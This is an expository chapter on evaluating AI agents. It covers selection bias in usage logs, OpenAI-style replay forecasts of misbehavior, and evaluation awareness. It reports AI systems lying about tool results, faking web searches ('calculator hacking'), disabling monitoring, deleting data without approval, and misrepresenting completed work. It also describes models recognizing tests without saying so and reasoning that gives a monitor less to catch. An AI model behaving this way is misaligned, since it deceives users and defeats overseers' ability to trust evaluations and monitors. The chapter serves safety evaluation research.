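METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent working seven times as fast would finish a task that takes a human 4 hours 49 minutes in about 41 minutes, close to the length of Claude Code's longest turns. The difference between a five-hour horizon and a 42-minute turn is therefore not evidence of an overhang. The horizon is also imprecise. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

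A better comparison measures both in human time. For its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated how long a human would need for the tasks in two million usage records, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's horizon for that model was about 2 hours. In ordinary use, success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours for requests through the developer interface and about 19 hours for conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic suggests that success extends to longer tasks in ordinary use because users can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, and because they choose tasks they expect Claude to complete.

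The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in success rates, because success declines slowly with task length. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports success of roughly 60% on developer-interface tasks under one hour and 45% on tasks over five hours. Success therefore drops only about 3 points per hour, so if selection raised every success rate by 5 points, the 50% horizon would lengthen by more than an hour.

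Real use sometimes produces shorter time horizons than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, estimated from models' benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier, which fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Human help probably matters too, because OpenAI counts only tasks that agents complete without intervention, while an attempt on Claude.ai can count as a success even if the user had to rescue it. Naam's ratios also rely on extrapolated horizons, which makes them less certain than ratios based on measured ones.

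### How much depends on the user

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude used the transcript to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who specified exactly which rules a script must enforce could therefore count as an expert without knowing how to program.

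The strictest outcome was verified success, which required a judgment that the session had succeeded and hard evidence such as passing tests or a matching code commit. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

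Experts might bring easier tasks. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from users in the same broad occupation group. This comparison still leaves differences within each group, such as experts' ability to recognize which requests an agent is likely to handle well.

The measures of expertise and success also overlap. One sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests are more likely to end up with the passing tests that verified success requires. The gap in at least partial success (77% for novices, 91% to 92% for intermediate users and above) is more convincing because that measure doesn't require hard evidence. However, a language model still judged both expertise and success from the same transcript.

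If the company's pilot users are all experienced programmers, its log will probably overstate how well the agent would do for novices. With verified success at 30% for experienced users and 15% for novices, an equal mix would have a rate of 22.5%. Overnight repairs would have no user, and the expertise study provides little evidence about that case because it leaves out non-interactive use.

### Reweighting the log

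When the log contains the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions, the company can reweight the log. The company calculates the agent's success rate on each kind of task, multiplies each rate by that kind's share of the work it cares about, and adds the products.

Suppose 90% of logged tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and 10% are hard, with a success rate of 30%. The raw success rate is

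0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84, or 84%

For an even mix of easy and hard tasks, it is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60, or 60%

The agent is the same in both calculations. The weights should match the mix of tasks the decision covers, so if the company expects 40% of overnight bugs to be hard, the relevant figure is 66%.

Differences this large occur in practice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. A team whose work was four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth serving code would see a success rate of about 68%, or about 36% if the proportions were reversed. A shift in the mix of tasks from one month to the next would change the success rate in the same way.

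Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 independent tasks in the original mix, the raw rate of 84% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The reweighted rate of 60% has a margin of about 4.6 points, because half of its weight comes from only 100 hard tasks.

If the log contains no hard tasks, reweighting can't produce an estimate. The success rate on hard tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the rate for an even mix could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Having only a few hard tasks is little better, since an agent that fixes three hard bugs out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37% on such bugs.

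Reweighting can also fail when there are plenty of cases, if users select tasks based on features that the log doesn't record. Suppose programmers can tell which hard bugs look tractable. The agent fixes 36% of those and 6% of the rest, and 80% of the hard bugs that programmers give it are tractable, so the log shows the 30% success rate from the example. If only 20% of the hard bugs arriving overnight are tractable, the agent will fix 12% of them, and its success rate on an even mix of easy and hard bugs will be 51% instead of the 60% estimated by reweighting. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this error. If programmers instead gave the agent the bugs they were stuck on, the estimate would be too low.

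### Filling the gaps

The easiest remedy is *stratified sampling*, dividing tasks into kinds and drawing a set number from each. If the company can grade 1,000 sessions from a larger log, it could choose 500 easy and 500 hard ones. For the even mix in the example, that would reduce the margin of error from 4.6 points to about 2.4. But a sample from the log can include only tasks that users chose to bring.

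The company can avoid that by picking open bugs of each kind at random and giving them to the agent, whether or not a programmer thinks it should get them. This also prevents selection on unrecorded features, because no programmer decides which bugs the agent receives. It takes more work, since some attempts will fail and someone has to clean up after them. Programmers may also resist, as METR's developers did, and the bias returns if they quietly take back the bugs they would rather fix themselves.

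Embedded tasks can test capabilities that the list of open bugs doesn't cover. To test whether the agent can locate a fault with interacting causes from an incomplete report, the company could plant one in a copy of a real project. Undoing an old fix takes less work than inventing a bug, and it restores a fault that really occurred and has a known repair. The company would have to remove the fix from the project's history, where the agent could otherwise find it. The agent would work with its usual tools and code, but an old bug may not resemble new ones. The company also has to keep planted faults out of the software its customers use.

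A fixed test is the best choice for tasks too rare or dangerous to embed in real work. It can also cover work that users keep for themselves. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a tiny share of its researchers' agents' output, which could mean that agents plan badly or that researchers like to do the planning themselves. METR has tested a related skill directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result is evidence of a weakness on this particular task, which a lack of examples in usage logs could not provide.

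| Remedy | Cost | Realism | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sample of the log | Low: mainly grading | High, for tasks users already bring | More precise success rates for each kind of logged task |
| Random sample of open work | Medium: failed attempts and staff time | High | Success on work that users would have kept back |
| Embedded tasks | Medium to high: writing tasks and keeping them contained | Fairly high, if the tasks resemble real ones | Success on chosen skills, with a known answer |
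| Fixed test for the gaps | High to build, lower to repeat | Often low | Capability on rare, dangerous or undelegated tasks |

Fixed tests can also compare people working with different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not hold tasks back, which avoided the selection problem in METR's earlier experiment. However, the result covers only one task, and the speedup could be quite different on another.

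Even repeating an existing test takes work. METR runs an agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in total, and then checks for cheating and technical failures. This usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Fixed tests also have a selection problem, because their designers choose the tasks. METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. A new benchmark may therefore contain too many tasks that models are expected to fail, whereas a log tends to contain too many that users expect to succeed. The company should also reweight results from a fixed test before using them to forecast overnight repairs.

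Even with these remedies, showing that failures are rare is expensive. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, and estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. If the company needs that reliability for each of its four kinds of bug, it would need about 1,200 varied tasks, and far fewer than 1% of them could have faulty tests. Having a programmer review each repair in the morning would probably cost less.

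## Testing a new model by replaying real conversations

The company's month of logs covers only the agent it already has. If the developer offers a newer model, the company could run a fixed test on it, or it could replay the conversations its programmers had with the old model and have the new one answer them. The replay method is called deployment simulation. OpenAI published it in June 2026, along with a comparison of the procedure's forecasts and what happened after release.

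### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Sample conversation openings.** They choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keep everything up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. **Generate the next reply.** The new model answers each opening in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
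3. **Look for new problems.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the graders and predict rates.** The evaluators add any new problems to their list and fix the grading instructions for each one. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** The same graders score real conversations with the new model. The evaluators then ask whether the audit missed an important problem, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast was.

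In a coding log, an opening might consist of a bug report, the old agent's failed fix and the programmer's complaint about it. The new agent writes the next reply, and the replay stops there. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

The fifth step makes the forecasts testable. A forecast of 20 lies per 100,000 replies can be checked against what happens in later use, whereas a benchmark score of 80% doesn't imply any particular rate there.

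### How OpenAI tested it

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation. The sample excluded business customers, the developer interface, OpenAI's coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

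The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which became the main ones, on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

The team compared the forecasts with two baselines. One used the previous model's rates as its predictions. The other was Challenging Prompts, a fixed test that covers nine of the disallowed-content categories and is built from real prompts that earlier models had handled badly.

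### Predicting the direction of change

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the fixed test, Challenging Prompts. Three of the fixed test's six misses concerned extremism, where all the models had perfect scores and the test therefore predicted no change. Harder prompts might correct this saturation. Without the three extremism cases, replays were right in 9 of 10 and the fixed test in 7 of 10.

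In the published figures, replays correctly predicted 8 of the 14 smaller changes and the fixed test predicted 9, so neither did much better than guessing. Only 4 of the 13 larger changes came from GPT-5.4, and replays predicted all four correctly.

### Predicting the rates

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behavior that occurs in 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

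In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88. This is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.2's old rates, used unchanged as forecasts, correlate with the same outcomes at about 0.87. Both correlations are high because some behaviors are over 100 times as common as others, whichever model is involved.

Williams and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases graders later found, then compared the average score of the replay forecasts with each baseline's. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to replays if they were no better than the baseline.

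| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Categories where replays beat the old rates | p | Categories where replays beat Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| After the pipeline update | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in the baselines | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a mistake in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and the other fixed a wrongly copied GPT-5.2 rate. Both made the baselines stronger, which is a sign of the team's honesty. But the forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either baseline, and the final advantage over Challenging Prompts is modest. That baseline was also weak at predicting rates, since it relied on a line fitted to only three earlier models in each category.

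A few categories show why the average was no better than assuming no change (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
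| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools. The rate tripled, so the old rate would have been a poor forecast. But the replay forecast for made-up facts was poor enough to offset that gain in the overall score. Without the made-up facts category, replays would have had a better average score than the old rates.

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was that this would almost disappear, but it became about three times as common. In 700,000 replies, that is the difference between about 12 forecast cases and about 246 at the actual rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current pipeline.

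They put more weight on categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where replays came closer than the old rates in 8 of 11 cases, compared with only 3 of 9 in the other categories. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but the evaluator can't know beforehand which rates will change. Choosing the ones that did also puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to choose the categories where the replay predicted a large change and then see how often one occurred.

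### Finding problems nobody had listed

The audit in step 3 has been tested on one real case, calculator hacking, which was the only significant new form of misalignment the team knew of in these deployments. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of replays would have detected it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is limited evidence that the audit would find subtler problems.

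For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, or about 20 cases in a sample of 700,000. Its audit of real conversations found no new kinds. The statistical argument depends on the audit never missing a problem with at least 10 cases in the sample, and one past success isn't enough to show that.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. If an arrow runs from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations supplied the openings, then

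(5.4 → 5.2) / actual rate = [(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate] × [(5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4)]

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first factor on the right is the error from the environment, because only the setting differs while the model and conversations stay the same. The second is the error from using old openings. These errors can partly cancel. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the old openings raise it by 60%, the forecast is only 20% too low.

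The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was sampling replies through different software from the real product's, a mismatch it has since fixed. Using more recent conversation openings might reduce the remaining error, since rates also drift while a single model is in use.

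This is fairly good news for the method, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. But the old openings worked well here between successive models in one family. Williams and colleagues warn that they might not work as well if a model could do something quite new and people started using it for that.

A developer can check the environment before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. OpenAI then compared replays of the same conversation openings by GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so that any error affecting both models equally would cancel out. It predicted, for example, that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

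However, OpenAI skipped the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the pipeline so much since making its forecasts that it could not check them fairly. Keeping a copy of the old pipeline and running it again after release would avoid this problem.

### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is harder to reproduce for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The files, servers and websites they used may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the damage that the evaluation is meant to predict.

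OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write the response that each tool would have given. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
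- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of a final turn and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with these aids, its rates of misbehavior were also close to those in the real sessions.

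The 49.5% result depends on the judge. The team had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's, and a better judge might still notice differences. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time in OpenAI's July tests and 42.6% in September.

A realistic response can also be wrong. If the simulator reports that a test suite passed when the real one would have failed, the session may still look normal. This error might matter little for predicting whether an agent will delete files without asking, but it matters a lot for judging whether the agent fixed the bug. The simulator can avoid such mistakes by running the command in the copied code, but not when the result depends on an outside service.

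The largest published comparison of agents by this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. With so few flagged replies, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%, assuming the tasks are independent.

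The comparison also assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching misbehavior in both models. The monitor reads their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the measured reduction could therefore come from misbehavior that the monitor missed. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also broke fewer restrictions in OpenAI's separate tests.

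### Public conversations as a substitute

Recent ChatGPT conversations are available only to OpenAI, so Williams and colleagues also tried replaying WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for free and agreed to share their conversations. The team used each of three models to generate new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

The mean error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. WildChat replays also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a 30% change.

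Errors varied widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models and found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, as in the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Yet replaying WildChat conversations did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, so a new model's bad behavior can appear even in replies to old and simple conversations.

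For a coding agent, a public collection of coding sessions such as SWE-chat would probably be a better source than WildChat. Forecasts from it would also need to be compared with real use before anyone relied on them.

### The limit on rare events

Replays can find only the failures that occur in the sample. If a failure happens in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent conversations is

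P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and a sample of one million, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10%. Other rates give quite different results for the same sample:

| Failure rate | Expected cases in one million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
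| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

An evaluator would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure. The grader would also have to recognize it, possibly from a single example. If a million replays show no cases of a failure, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs less than about three times in a million conversations. A product that handles a billion conversations could still produce up to about 3,000 such failures.

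Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the openings where failures are most likely, then correcting for the bias. Suppose a coding agent's worst failures all occur in the one conversation in 1,000 that involves deleting data. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations overall then occurs once in 10,000 of these, and replaying 30,000 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Finding that many would still require a pool of about 30 million conversations, but sorting conversations takes much less compute than replaying them. The approach fails if nobody thought to look for the dangerous kind of opening, or if such openings arise only from something no earlier model could do.

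### Using replays to measure capability

OpenAI suggests that the method could forecast any property of a deployed model. The published checks, however, concern misbehavior, which is a matter of propensity. Laying the method out in ECD's terms shows how much would have to change for a claim such as "this agent can fix bugs in unfamiliar code without help":

| Part of ECD | In OpenAI's study | For the bug-fixing claim |
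|---|---|---|
| Competency model | 20 listed behaviors, each reported as a separate rate | Bug fixing and its four sub-skills |
| Evidence model | A grader labels one reply, and the share flagged is the estimate | Tests or expert reviewers judge the finished repair |
| Task model | Openings drawn at random from whatever users brought | Openings classified by kind of bug and by the help already given |
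| Assembly model | A sample large enough to measure uncommon behaviors | A minimum number of each kind of bug |

The method already follows ECD's most important rule, since the evaluators decide how to score the results before they see them. Its task model is weak, because the test leaves out any task that is missing from the log.

A bigger obstacle is that the new agent gives only one reply. A grader can often recognize a lie in one reply, but a repair may take several turns. The opening also contains the old agent's work. If the old agent had already located the fault, the new agent's repair doesn't show that it could have located the fault itself. If the old agent had left the code in a mess, the new agent starts at a disadvantage.

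Sampling user messages at random would also overrepresent difficult bugs in a success rate meant to count each bug once, because a bug that took 20 messages is 20 times as likely to be sampled as a bug that took one. This isn't a problem for OpenAI's forecasts, which are about the share of replies.

The reasoning settings may also need to change. For an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings in use, which cover most usage, and measured capability at maximum effort to find an upper bound. A replay at everyday settings would predict how often an agent succeeds in everyday use, but could underestimate what it can do.

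To test whether replays can support the bug-fixing claim, a study would therefore start each replay at the original bug report, before the old agent had done anything. It would let the new agent work until it finished in a real copy of the project, without access to the later fix, and would run real tests instead of simulated ones. The evaluators would register a predicted success rate for each kind of bug, then leave the harness, graders and pipeline unchanged until they had checked the predictions.

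After release, evaluators would give the new agent a random sample of incoming bugs to avoid the selection bias in ordinary logs. Reviewers who don't know the forecast would judge the repairs. The forecast should also be more accurate than two simpler ones, one that assumes the new agent will match the old agent's success rate and one based on the new agent's score on a fixed benchmark.

Such a study could be much smaller than OpenAI's because successful repairs are common. With 1,000 independent bugs, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But the study would take longer, since each release tests only one forecast for each kind of bug. Some releases would also have to be large improvements, because when successive models barely differ, it is hard to make a more accurate forecast than the old success rate.

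## Checking whether the model can tell it is being tested

A replay can predict how a new model will behave in real conversations only if the model responds to the replay as it would to a real user. Other tests depend on a similar assumption. If a model acts differently because it recognizes a test, its score may poorly predict its behavior in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

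### Four things called evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Researchers use it for four different things, and each has its own method of measurement:

| What the model does | How evaluators measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies a transcript as a test | Show it tests and real conversations and ask which is which | The question itself suggests a test |
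| Represents the difference internally | Look for a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text | The pattern may reflect the format of the text |
| Says that it is in a test | Have a grader search its reasoning and replies | A model can recognize a test without saying so |
| Behaves differently | Give it the same task with and without signs of a test | Adding the signs may also change the task |

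A model can do one of these without the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on up to 37 open models. Only one of the 15 correlations between the results was statistically significant: models that were better at classifying transcripts were less resistant to changes in how a request was framed. With so few models, the experiments could easily have missed a modest correlation, so some of the other measures may be weakly related. But an evaluator can't use one measure as a substitute for the rest.

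### Asking the model

The most direct method is to ask the model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They used a fifth of the transcripts to choose, for each model, up to five of the best-performing versions of the question from a set of 20. A transcript's score was the share of the chosen versions to which the model answered "evaluation".

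They summarized the results as *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

The wording of the question strongly affects the model's answer. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench, it gave scores of 0.05 or less. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it gave scores above 0.89. Both answers are reasonable, because the benchmark consists of real bugs. Using the same set of questions for every model also lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so an apparent difference between two models may come from the choice of questions.

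Li and colleagues treat the result of asking as an upper bound on how well a model recognizes tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. However, asking about tests may itself make a model suspect one, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. If the question raises suspicion equally for tests and real conversations, AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the transcripts rank. The bound also depends on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

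### Why silence does not show unawareness

Developers usually report how often a model mentions being tested, because a grader can count such remarks in an ordinary transcript. The UK AI Security Institute found that this number can move in the opposite direction from recognition. As Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report, the institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6:

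| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The ability to recognize tests more than tripled while remarks about being tested fell by about four fifths, so counting only the remarks would be misleading. Neither figure shows whether Opus 4.6 recognized the tests while it was working on them. It may have recognized them without saying so, or the later question may have prompted the thought.

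A model's activations might show whether it can tell it is being tested, without anyone asking it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, they compared activations on 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. They used the difference to build a *linear probe*, a simple formula that scores how test-like a prompt is. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real chat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

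The models rarely mentioned a test, though. A grader found no sign that the model knew it was being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and remarks about testing in the replies stayed below 0.19. Such remarks were so rare that even a perfect match would have produced a correlation of only about 0.4, but in four of the six models the measured value was no higher than a random pattern could produce. When the researchers strengthened the test-like pattern, three of the four models they tried made more of these remarks, so the pattern has some connection to what models say about tests, even though it doesn't predict when they will say it.

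Probes can also pick up on a prompt's format instead of whether it is a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual chat, classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. It also missed every test prompt written in a conversational style. When the training data included tests and ordinary requests in both formats, the false alarm rate fell to 7.2% and the probe caught all the conversational tests.

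That second probe may still have learned a shortcut. The conversational tests all came from one dialogue benchmark, so the probe could have been detecting that benchmark's style. The study also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. It is good evidence that format can skew a probe's results, but weaker evidence that better training data solves the problem.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case with a known answer. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognized a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether three kinds of method could predict the symbol from earlier activations: linear probes, methods that translate activations into likely words, and methods that use a second model to answer questions about the activations. None of them predicted the symbol consistently better than chance.

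The symbol is also an imperfect label. When told which model family it belonged to, the trained model printed § in 99.7% of replies to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in none of its replies to AgentHarm, which asks agents to do harmful tasks. The model may have learned to print the symbol mainly for exam questions. However, adding a statement that the conversation was an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 94.3%, which supports using the symbol as a label.

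*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns in a behavioral audit, the model showed internal signs of awareness that it was being tested but didn't mention it. It did mention it in about 1.1% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. If those figures are roughly right, the model's remarks revealed only about one in seven of the clear cases. But current methods for reading activations are unreliable, so the true share could be quite different.

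### Tests, replays and real traffic compared

Williams and colleagues compared tests with real use as part of their work on replays. GPT-5.2 produced all the replies, and separate copies of it classified each transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. Monitors also searched the reasoning for two kinds of remark, one of which was an explicit statement that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.

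The other was *metagaming*, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that reasons about hidden tests for its code is metagaming. So is one that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation, even if the model believes it is talking to a real user.

Williams and colleagues found these rates:

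| Source of transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
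| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |

The replays were much closer to real traffic than any of the tests were. If GPT-5.2 misbehaved only in conversations it would not classify as evaluations, a replay's forecast would change by less than half a percent of its value, because such conversations make up 94.6% of real traffic and 94.9% of replays. In the scheming tests, the model could then misbehave in only about one transcript in 10,000.

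The SWE-Bench row shows why one measure isn't enough. The detector recognized every transcript and the model often reasoned about grading, but it never mentioned an alignment test, as we would expect, since SWE-Bench measures capability. A developer who reported only the middle column could wrongly conclude that the model had treated SWE-Bench as ordinary work.

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Most of its false alarms on real traffic involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It may therefore have recognized the usual format of a test but inferred little about why someone had written it.

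The comparison is limited in what it can show about coding agents because the real traffic was ordinary ChatGPT conversation, while several of the tests were agentic coding tasks. Part of the gap could reflect the difference between chat and coding. Li and colleagues included coding sessions in their real-use transcripts, which may be one reason their models separated tests from real use less cleanly. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a developer testing a new model would be replaying conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies.

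Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, between how often Beam, an open model, remarked on being tested during safety evaluations and how often it did so when replying to WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. The rates were similar except in evaluations based on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In those, Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which the company thinks may be useful behavior.

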